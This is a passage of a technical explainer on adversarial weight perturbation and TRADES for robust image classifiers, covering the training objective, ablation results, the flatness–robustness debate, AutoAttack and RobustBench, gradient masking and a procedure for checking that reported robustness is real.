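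### Deriving the objective

AWP therefore minimises two things together, the adversarial loss and its rise when the weights shift by v:

$$\rho(w) + \big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big] = \rho(w+v)$$

The two ρ(w) terms cancel, which leaves the loss at the shifted weights. AWP uses the most damaging shift within a limit, so the full problem is

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w+v, x_i', y_i)$$

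where w_l and v_l are the weights and the shift in layer l. The limit γ is a fraction of each layer's norm, because typical weights differ in size between layers and because of the ReLU rescaling described above.

The attack finds a separate x′ for each image, while the maximisation over v finds one weight shift for all of them. Moving the maximum over v inside the sum would change the problem, because each image would then get its own worst-case network.

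A first-order approximation shows what the extra maximum does. When γ is small, the worst shift in each layer points along the gradient, so

$$\max_v \rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + \gamma\sum_l \|w_l\|\,\|\nabla_l\,\rho(w)\|$$

AWP acts roughly like PGD-AT with a penalty on the size of the weight gradient in each layer. Differentiating that penalty directly would require computing second derivatives. AWP avoids this by taking the gradient at the shifted weights w + v, which approximately includes the second-derivative term, since ∇ρ(w + v) ≈ ∇ρ(w) + Hv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ρ.

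### Running one AWP step

With the default settings, PGD-AT with AWP runs each training step as follows:

1. Draw a batch and run PGD on each image, using the current weights w.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
3. In each layer, scale that gradient to length γ‖w_l‖. This is the shift v_l.
4. Move to w + v and compute the gradient of the loss on the same attacked images there.
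5. Return to w and apply the gradient from step 4.

In symbols, with g_l for the gradient in layer l from step 2 and η for the learning rate,

$$v_l = \gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+v)$$

A more thorough version takes several smaller steps on the weights. If the shift in any layer grows longer than γ‖w_l‖, the algorithm scales it back to that length. It can also alternate between attacking the images again at w + v and recomputing the shift.

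Suppose a layer has only two weights, w = (3, 4), and γ = 0.01. The layer's norm is 5, so the shift can have a length of at most 0.05. If the gradient scaled to length 1 is (0.6, −0.8), the shift is (0.03, −0.04) and the shifted weights are (3.03, 3.96). Suppose the gradient there is (0.2, −0.1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The update subtracts (0.02, −0.01) from the original weights:

$$(3, 4) - 0.1\times(0.2, -0.1) = (2.98, 4.01)$$

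If the code did not restore w before applying the update, the weights would end at (3.01, 3.97). The shift is more than twice as long as the update, so this error would move the weights toward higher loss at every step.

For TRADES, the image attack in step 1 maximises the KL divergence, as usual. The loss in steps 2 and 4 is then the whole TRADES loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_{w+v}(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w+v}(x_i)\,\|\,p_{w+v}(x_i')\big)$$

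The subscript shows which weights produce the prediction. The shift in step 3 therefore raises the clean loss as well as the penalty, and β affects the direction of the shift but not its length. After shifting the weights, an implementation must recompute both the clean and the attacked predictions. Reusing the clean prediction computed during the attack would mean comparing outputs from two different sets of weights.

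### What the ablations found

The AWP paper tested these choices by training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and measuring robust accuracy under PGD-20. Taking 5 or 10 steps on the weights gave almost the same result as taking one. Alternating two or three times between images and weights improved only slightly on the 55.39% from a single round. The default is therefore one round with one weight step, which adds about 8% to the training time. Limiting the shift by its ℓ1 norm instead of its ℓ2 norm also made almost no difference.

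The size of the weight perturbation, γ, matters more. Both PGD-AT and TRADES improved notably for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, although their best values differed. As γ grew, the loss landscape became flatter and the gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank. The landscape was flattest at γ = 0.02, but robust accuracy had fallen on both the training and test sets.

The direction of the weight perturbation matters most. Random shifts barely raised the loss of a PGD-AT network until they were nearly as long as the weights (γ = 1), while an adversarial shift with γ = 0.005 raised it sharply. Training with random shifts barely improved test robustness up to γ = 0.3 and reduced it at γ = 0.6 and above. Random shifts at γ = 1 made the loss landscape about as flat as AWP did at γ = 0.005, but they also made the network hard to train. This is a second case in which a flat landscape did not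 bring high robust accuracy.

Other regularisers reduced overfitting without raising peak robust accuracy. The table compares them with AWP, using the settings Rice and colleagues found best for the other methods. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise large weights, cutout hides a patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Clean accuracy is from the best checkpoint.

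| Training | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| with ℓ1 regularisation | 51.95% | 48.76% | 82.77% |
| with ℓ2 regularisation | 51.60% | 47.37% | 81.05% |
| with cutout | 52.78% | 50.37% | 80.99% |
| with mixup | 52.87% | 49.76% | 78.76% |
| with AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |

AWP is the only addition that clearly beats early-stopped PGD-AT. It also produced smaller weights in the deeper layers, but these probably do not explain the gain on their own, because ℓ2 regularisation also penalises large weights and did not raise the peak.

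Rice and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the other regularisers. The only exception they found was extra unlabelled data, which gave 59.8% robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint without it.

### The gain and its clean cost

At the last epoch, AWP's robust accuracy is 10.29 points higher than PGD-AT's, but early stopping alone gives PGD-AT 8.35 of those points. A fair comparison uses the best checkpoints, where AWP gains 2.60 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.57 points of clean accuracy. That is 0.7 points gained per point lost, close to the rate for raising β from 3 to 4 in TRADES with ResNet-18. If all mistakes are equally harmful, AWP is better than PGD-AT only when attackers alter more than 58% of the inputs.

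The cost depends on the task. Each entry below gives the best checkpoint's clean accuracy, then its robust accuracy.

| Dataset and limit | PGD-AT, clean / robust | With AWP, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 85.57% / 52.79% | 82.00% / 55.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 56.33% / 27.22% | 54.19% / 30.71% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 92.18% / 53.36% | 93.85% / 59.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 89.57% / 69.15% | 90.18% / 72.69% |
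| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 62.65% / 41.33% | 65.07% / 45.60% |

AWP lowers clean accuracy only on CIFAR images with the ℓ∞ limit, which are the hardest cases here. The ℓ2 limit of 128/255 is easier to withstand, and house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles. Network capacity may also matter, because wide networks lose much less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that AWP narrows the gap but also undermines the improvement in robustness. It proposes a criterion for deciding when to perturb the weights, instead of treating every image alike, and finds that the perturbation is essential on attacked images whose loss is already small. This fits the idea that overfitting comes from images the network has already learned, and that perturbing the weights on the rest mainly makes learning harder.

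### Choosing γ, warm-up and the stopping point

A γ of 0.005 is a sensible starting value. It lies in the range that worked for both PGD-AT and TRADES, and the AWP paper also used it for its wide networks. If compute allows, 0.002 and 0.01 are also worth comparing with it on held-out images. The optimum for ResNet-18 is unclear because the paper reports the same 55.39% and 54.73% in two places, once with γ = 0.01 and once with 0.005.

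The training curves help in choosing γ. If robust accuracy on held-out images still falls late in training, γ is probably too small. Stutz and colleagues found that overfitting returns when the weight perturbation is too weak. If robust accuracy is low on both training and held-out images, γ is probably too large. Since AWP and a large β can both lower clean accuracy, a β chosen without AWP may be too high once AWP is added.

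Warm-up means training for a few epochs before switching on the weight perturbation. The original algorithm perturbs the weights from the first step. GitHub user yj373's code for a later variant, *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, includes an example run of 200 epochs with a warm-up of 5, 10 weight steps and γ = 0.0125. A short warm-up should do little harm, because the gap is small early in training, but there is no clear evidence that it helps. The larger γ belongs to a different method and is a poor default for AWP.

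With AWP, the stopping point matters less but still has to be chosen. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.66 points lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one. Holding out 1,000 training images and keeping the checkpoint that does best on them has little downside, and it guards against a γ that is too small. Both published best figures are for checkpoints chosen by test accuracy, so a run that uses held-out images may score slightly lower.

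### The PAC-Bayes argument

The AWP paper also gives a theoretical reason for flattening the landscape. It starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data of a network with random noise u in its weights. With ρ now counting mistakes under attack, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training images,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big] \le \rho(w) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}$$

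P is a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred at zero and chosen before training. The term in braces is the average rise in error when noise shifts the weights, which is a measure of sharpness. If u is Gaussian with standard deviation α‖w‖ in every direction, the last term becomes a constant. The average rise cannot exceed the worst-case rise, so by this argument AWP controls the bound by minimising the worst-case rise.

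The final step does not hold for the shifts that AWP uses. Gaussian noise can be of any size, so the maximum that bounds its average must cover every possible setting of the weights. AWP searches only a small ball around w, where the maximum can be lower than the average over Gaussian noise. It also takes a single gradient step, which may miss the maximum even within that ball. The bound is on the error rate of a network with noisy weights, while AWP trains on cross-entropy and the finished network has no noise.

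The constant is also a problem, because it makes the last term far larger than 1, the highest possible error rate. Noise with standard deviation α‖w‖ in each of 11 million directions has a total length of about 3,300α‖w‖, so matching AWP's shift at γ = 0.005 requires α to be about 0.0000015. The KL divergence is 1/(2α²), which makes the last term about 8,400. The paper gives 1/(2α) instead, but even that makes the term about 10. With the correct KL divergence, the term falls below 1 only if the noise is about 42 times as long as the weight vector, which would destroy the trained network.

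Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, also note that the bound behind AWP relies on Gaussian weight shifts. Their own theory treats worst-case shifts directly, but it concerns networks whose weights an attacker or a hardware fault might change, so it does not supply the missing guarantee for attacked images. The PAC-Bayes argument therefore motivates AWP, but the case for using AWP depends on experiments.

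### Measuring flatness with numbers

Plots are a weak basis for comparing methods, because someone has to judge by eye which curve is flatter. Stutz and colleagues found that a smaller batch size or a different optimiser improved robustness while making the landscape look less flat. They replaced the plots with two measures of how much the loss on attacked test images rises when the weights shift. The average-case measure uses random shifts of up to half the norm of each layer's weights, and the worst-case measure uses adversarial shifts of up to 0.075% of that norm. For both measures, they ran fresh attacks on the shifted network.

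Across all of Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, the average-case measure correlated at 0.85 with the loss under attack, and the worst-case measure at only 0.54. AWP's design would suggest the opposite order. They caution that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen size of shift and so harder to compare across methods. The measure that best predicts robustness is also not necessarily the best one to train against, as the failure of training with random shifts suggests.

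The table shows some of their ResNet-18 results. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and lower sharpness means a flatter loss landscape. AutoAugment applies a learned set of image transformations, Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima, and label smoothing trains the model on less certain labels.

| Training | Training robust accuracy | Test robust accuracy | Test, early-stopped | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
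|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |

AWP reduces both average-case and worst-case sharpness. The original plots could not establish the worst-case result because they followed random directions. But AutoAugment, which isn't designed to reduce sharpness, has about a quarter of AWP's worst-case sharpness and almost the same robust accuracy. Entropy-SGD has the lowest average-case sharpness, yet its robust accuracy is 4.3 points below AWP's. Label smoothing nearly halves the average-case sharpness of PGD-AT but adds only 1.6 points of robust accuracy. It mostly makes the network less confident in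 its mistakes, which lowers the loss without correcting them.

AWP cuts the robust generalisation gap from 52.1 points to 11.2. Lower robust accuracy on the training set accounts for 32.4 points of that reduction and higher robust accuracy on the test set for only 8.5, so the gap on its own is a poor target.

With early stopping, AWP leads PGD-AT by 1.0 point in this table, compared with 2.60 points in the AWP paper. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and their comparison is too imprecise to confirm or rule out the larger gain.

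### Whether flatness causes robustness

These correlations don't show whether flatness produces robustness or whether good regularisation produces both. The question was still open when *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) used the same kind of landscape plot and asked whether flatter models are always more robust. AWP is some evidence that flatness causes robustness, because it targets flatness directly and robust accuracy rises. But it also changes other things, such as how closely the network fits its training images, and a very large γ increases flatness but reduces robustness.

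Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, dispute the general claim that flat minima make networks robust. They studied the sharpness of the loss on a single image with respect to the weights w of the last layer:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here φ is the input to that layer and p_j is the probability of class j. The sum is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain, even if it is wrong. When Walter and colleagues tracked PGD attacks of 8/255 step by step, sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then dropped almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

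Greater confidence alone can lower this measure. If a two-class network's logits differ by 2, multiplying its last-layer weights by 5 raises the difference to 10 and lowers κ by a factor of about 90. The predicted class stays the same for every possible image, so every successful attack still succeeds. In experiments by Walter and colleagues, this kind of scaling widened the region around each image where the loss stayed nearly constant, but not enough to prevent attacks from changing the label.

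This is a good objection to treating flatness as a certificate of robustness, but a weaker one to AWP, because Walter and colleagues used ordinarily trained networks and measured sharpness at individual images. AWP flattens the average loss on attacked images, including those the network gets wrong. Scaling up the last layer would make the loss on those mistakes larger and more sensitive to the weights, so greater confidence alone could not satisfy AWP's objective.

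Walter and colleagues also derived a guarantee that flatness makes a model robust within a small radius of each image. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disproved it. The derivation assumes that the loss gradient is zero for every training image, but at a minimum of the training loss only the average gradient has to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, the gradients of three training examples cancel, and the loss on one of them rises over 210 times as much as the guarantee allows. The observation that attacks end in flat regions does not depend on this guarantee.

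Opazo also found that adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix changes ‖w‖, and therefore κ, even though it shifts all the logits equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. It would also change AWP's limit γ‖w_l‖ for that layer. The per-layer limit therefore removes the effect of ReLU rescaling, but AWP still depends partly on how the weights represent a classifier. Weight decay probably keeps this effect small in practice, because it shrinks any component that does not help the predictions.

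### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for improving clean accuracy that also trains at adversarially shifted weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w+v, x_i, y_i)$$

Like AWP, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) normally finds the weight perturbation v with one gradient step. But SAM uses clean images, and its basic form sets one limit r on the size of v for the whole network instead of a separate limit for each layer. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes AWP as a combination of SAM and adversarial training.

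They also asked whether SAM gives any robustness without training on attacked images. In a linear layer, changing the input by δ changes the output by Wδ, and changing the weights by V changes the output by Vx. Later layers that tolerate one kind of change may tolerate the other. To make this precise, they used a problem like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable input and many weak ones that an attacker can reverse. SAM multiplies the relative weight on the reliable input by about 1 + 2r²/3, an increase of 0.7% at r = 0.1. Adversarial training multiplies it by η/(η − ε), where η is the average strength of a weak input, so the relative weight doubles when ε is half of η.

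In their experiments, too, SAM had the weaker effect. The table shows results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PGD-AT and AWP networks were trained with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ2 limit 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| PGD-AT | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 82.0% | 80.1% |

SAM adds 20 points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy, but the attack is very mild. Changing every colour value by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 14 times as large as the attack's ℓ2 limit. Even against this attack, PGD-AT is nearly 28 points ahead of SAM, so flattening the loss landscape on clean images does not replace training on attacked ones. Adding AWP to PGD-AT raises robust accuracy by only 0.6 points here and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points, which makes it a poor choice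 for someone who expects perturbations this small.

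## Testing whether a trained model is as robust as it looks

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a stronger attack can lower it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* trained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The model scores 56.33% under PGD-20 and 53.08% under AutoAttack, a difference of 325 of the 10,000 test images.

Those two figures may come from different networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured 53.08% robust accuracy for the official TRADES network, which has slightly higher clean accuracy than the AWP paper's version (84.92% against 84.65%). The correction is about the same size for the official network alone, where AutoAttack lowered the originally reported 56.43% by 3.35 points.

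Other methods can lose more accuracy than TRADES when tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD-20. In the AWP paper's results, MART falls from 58.56% under PGD-20 to 51.10% under AutoAttack. It is 2.2 percentage points ahead of TRADES under PGD-20 but 2.0 points behind under AutoAttack, so someone who chose between them by PGD-20 accuracy would choose the less robust method.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack can be too high, and only a proof can limit by how much. Croce and Hein give an example on MNIST with a network trained to be provably robust. Verification guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the network keeps 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true value lies between the two. TRADES and AWP networks on CIFAR-10 have no such guaranteed minimum.

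### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-iteration run, the first three checks come after iterations 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has not improved, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

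Cross-entropy fails when a network is extremely confident. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. Multiplying every logit by 100 never changes the predicted class, but the second class's probability becomes about e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

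$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive when the network misclassifies the input.

AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD and then two older attacks, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. The last column gives the official TRADES network's accuracy under each attack alone.

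| Attack | How it searches | What it catches | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss, with automatic step sizes | Results that depended on a poor step size | 55.28% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | Vanishing cross-entropy gradients | 53.10% |
| Targeted FAB | Seeks the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Some masked gradients that defeat APGD | 53.45% |
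| Square Attack | Tries random changes and sees only the output scores | Gradients that are missing or useless | 59.43% |
| All four | Counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds | | 53.08% |

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack can query the network up to 5,000 times. An image that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient iterations in total, compared with 20 in PGD-20.

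On the TRADES network, the targeted DLR attack breaks all but two of the images that the four attacks break together. Using several attacks matters for more unusual defences. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

More PGD steps alone would not have produced the TRADES correction. In the AWP paper, going from 20 to 100 steps lowers the robust accuracy of TRADES by only 0.26 points. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) kept the number of steps at 100 and changed the loss. The official TRADES network's robust accuracy was 55.21% with cross-entropy, 53.94% with the C&W loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one), and 53.27% with a new loss designed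 to reduce rounding errors. The last attack comes within 0.2 points of AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation, so it is useful for repeated checks during development.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that needs much more computation. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

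### Which models RobustBench accepts

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust classifiers with AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for entry, because models that break them can defeat standard attacks without being robust:

- The network must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input. This excludes defences that round the input to a few levels.
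- The same image must always produce the same output, which excludes randomised defences.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

TRADES and AWP change only the training, so an ordinary network trained with either meets all three requirements. Each entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, so the maintainers can run the test themselves. They temporarily accept some entries without weights and mark them as unverified. The perturbation limits under the ℓ∞ norm are fixed at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

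The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. For its three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, outside attacks lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. This small difference suggests that AutoAttack is reliable for networks of the same kind, but the attacks are similar, so a stronger one may still exist.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, so it should not beat attacks that have access to the weights. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the figure to 7.4%. For the official TRADES network, Square Attack lowers accuracy by at most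 another 0.02 points.

RobustBench lists only robust models, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy each one lost. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind and adds ordinarily trained networks for comparison.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when following them does not lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist nearby. An attacker who searches another way can still find these examples. The rescaled logits above are a simple case.

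In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD-AT, by Mądry and colleagues, was one of the two that did not rely on masking. Most of the masking came from the design of the defence, such as a step with no derivative or random changes to the input. A network with an ordinary architecture can also learn to mask its gradients during training, which is harder to notice.

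Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

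Each of these signs is good evidence of a failed attack, but their absence is much weaker evidence of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list is not a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise into the network, because some masking produces none of the five signs.

### When a TRADES run only looks robust

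*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that the usual three-point correction is not the same for every run. The study trained TRADES networks repeatedly while varying β, the batch size, the learning rate and the dataset. It then compared each network's PGD accuracy on validation images with its AutoAttack accuracy on test images, and counted a run as unstable if the PGD figure was much higher.

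Instability depends on chance as well as settings, so one successful run doesn't show that a configuration is stable. It was more common with smaller batches, a lower β, a higher learning rate, and more classes (CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10).

The 2019 β sweep of ResNet-18 relied on PGD-20 alone. If some of the low-β networks masked their gradients, their true robust accuracy was lower than the table shows, and raising β improved robustness more than it seemed to. The later sweep with AutoAttack avoids this problem, but it has no results for β below 3.

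To diagnose the cause, the study used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much loss an attack has left to gain. If g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′, then for an ℓ∞ limit around the clean image x

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} (z-x')\cdot g = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

For example, suppose an attack can change each value in a two-value image by at most 8 brightness levels. It has raised the first value by 8 and lowered the second by 2, and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.3). The first value is already at its limit. Lowering the second by another 6 would add about 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 to the loss, so the FOSC is 1.8. A FOSC near zero means that, judging by the local gradient, the attack has finished.

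Unstable runs had high FOSC values, meaning that the attack used in training stopped at images where the gradient still pointed to a higher loss. This was a sign that the loss surface had become too irregular for the attack to climb in a few fixed steps. The study identified gradient masking as the cause of the instability, based on the FOSC values, the attack losses and the gradients.

FOSC cannot detect every kind of masking. When the gradient vanishes, as it does with the rescaled logits, both terms in the formula are zero and the attack appears to have fully converged. Although a high FOSC is a useful warning, a model with a low FOSC therefore still needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

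The study also changed the training attack to maximise cross-entropy with the label instead of the KL divergence, and the problem disappeared. This is its most informative experiment, because it points to TRADES's search for x′ as the source of the problem. One plausible explanation is that the KL gradient is so weak near the clean image that irregularities in the network's output there can misdirect the attack. With cross-entropy, however, the attack needs labels and no longer looks for the x′ that maximises the KL penalty.

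Some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training, and PGD and AutoAttack gave similar results again. The proposed remedy tries to induce this recovery by adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever the FOSC rises above a threshold. The study also suggests safer settings or retraining, which are simpler for someone who needs only one network.

AWP does not protect against the problem, since all ten runs that used it were unstable. If the runs were independent, this would be unlikely unless the underlying rate of instability was above about 74%. But AWP does not always cause masking. In the AWP paper, TRADES with AWP scores 59.27% under PGD-20 and 56.17% under AutoAttack, a gap of 3.1 points, which is about the same as for TRADES alone. The published gain from AWP therefore holds under AutoAttack, but a new run with different settings needs to be tested separately.

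There has been little follow-up work. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, treats the safety of TRADES as contested and builds a FOSC check into a testing tool that screens models before running the attacks that need more compute. Talluri reports that the screening was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure does not measure how many masked networks it missed. Talluri reviewed the TRADES finding without repeating the training runs, so the evidence on how often such runs go wrong still comes from one study.

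### A checking procedure

The checks run from cheap to expensive. All but the final measurement can use held-out training images.

1. **Compare one-step and many-step attacks.** Run FGSM, PGD-20 and PGD-100. Accuracy should fall and then level off, as it does for the AWP paper's TRADES network: 61.32%, 56.33% and 56.07%. A bad result is FGSM leaving lower accuracy than PGD, which means that PGD is getting stuck. If accuracy is still falling quickly at 100 steps, the attack needs more steps or a different step size. Then raise ε until the attacker can replace the whole image. Accuracy should reach zero, and any image that survives exposes a fault in the attack.

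2. **Compare PGD with AutoAttack.** For TRADES on CIFAR-10, PGD-20 is normally about three points higher. A gap above five points deserves investigation, and so does AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack. A large gap does not prove that training went wrong, since MART loses more than seven points, but it does mean that the PGD figure is useless. This check is necessary even if the first one looks perfect. *MemLoss* (2025) tested a TRADES-based network for masking by increasing PGD's steps and restarts, and rightly used AutoAttack as well, because a plateau shows only that one attack has stopped improving.

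3. **Repeat over seeds.** Train at least three networks with the chosen settings and run the second check on each. A bad result is one network whose PGD accuracy is unusually high while its AutoAttack accuracy is ordinary or low. Three good runs are limited reassurance: if one run in five were unstable, all three would still look fine about half the time. When a seed fails, try a larger batch, a lower learning rate or a higher β before training more networks.

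4. **Choose the checkpoint on held-out data.** Early stopping usually keeps the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy. In an unstable run this can select the very epoch at which masking is worst. Take the few epochs with the highest PGD accuracy, run AutoAttack on each with the held-out images, and keep the winner. A sudden jump in PGD accuracy that AutoAttack does not confirm is a bad result. The test set should play no part in the choice. The AWP paper's main results instead give the highest test score for each attack separately, so the figures in one row may come from different epochs of the same run.

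5. **Try an adaptive attack where warning signs appear.** An adaptive attack is one that someone designs for the particular model. For a plain TRADES or AWP network, reasonable first attempts are more restarts of Square Attack, a different loss, and adversarial images transferred from a seed that passed the earlier checks. A bad result is any attack that lowers accuracy well below AutoAttack's figure. The lower figure then replaces AutoAttack's.

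For the second check, a sample is enough to reveal a large gap, but the final figure should use the whole test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which is too few to distinguish between methods that differ by one percentage point.

The fifth check is essential if anyone adds another defence to the trained network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) show how badly AutoAttack can overestimate robustness in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. That defence classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Attacking a version that used simple averaging, then transferring the resulting images to the real model, lowered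 accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. RobustBench's ban on randomness would have excluded this model.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a deterministic defence. Some networks have extra "dummy" classes, and the defence recovers the correct label when the network predicts one of them. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) points out that standard attacks stop once any class other than the correct one wins. They therefore push the image into a dummy class, and the measured robustness is too high. The attacker has to aim for a real wrong class.

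Attack code can also contain errors that make a model look too weak. In the first version of their report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues chained several attacks and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change after k attacks could reach k times 8/255. They now save the adversarial images to disk and score them against the original data with a separate script. The same script can confirm that every colour value is within ε of the original and inside the valid range. This takes a few lines of code and applies to all five checks.

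## Robust accuracies reported on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Papers report robust accuracies for TRADES and AWP using different networks, training images, attacks and rules for choosing a checkpoint. Any of these can change a result by more than the training method does. The table below gives the main wide-network results on CIFAR-10 from Zhang and colleagues and from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the AWP paper. The perturbation limit is 0.031 in the first three rows and 8/255 in the rest. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on another dataset, and RST stands for robust self-training.

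| Training | Network | Extra data | Attack | Clean | Robust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (2017 network) | WRN-34-10 | none | PGD-20 | 87.30% | 47.04% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TRADES, β = 1 | WRN-34-10 | none | PGD-20 | 88.64% | 49.14% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TRADES, β = 6 | WRN-34-10 | none | PGD-20 | 84.92% | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
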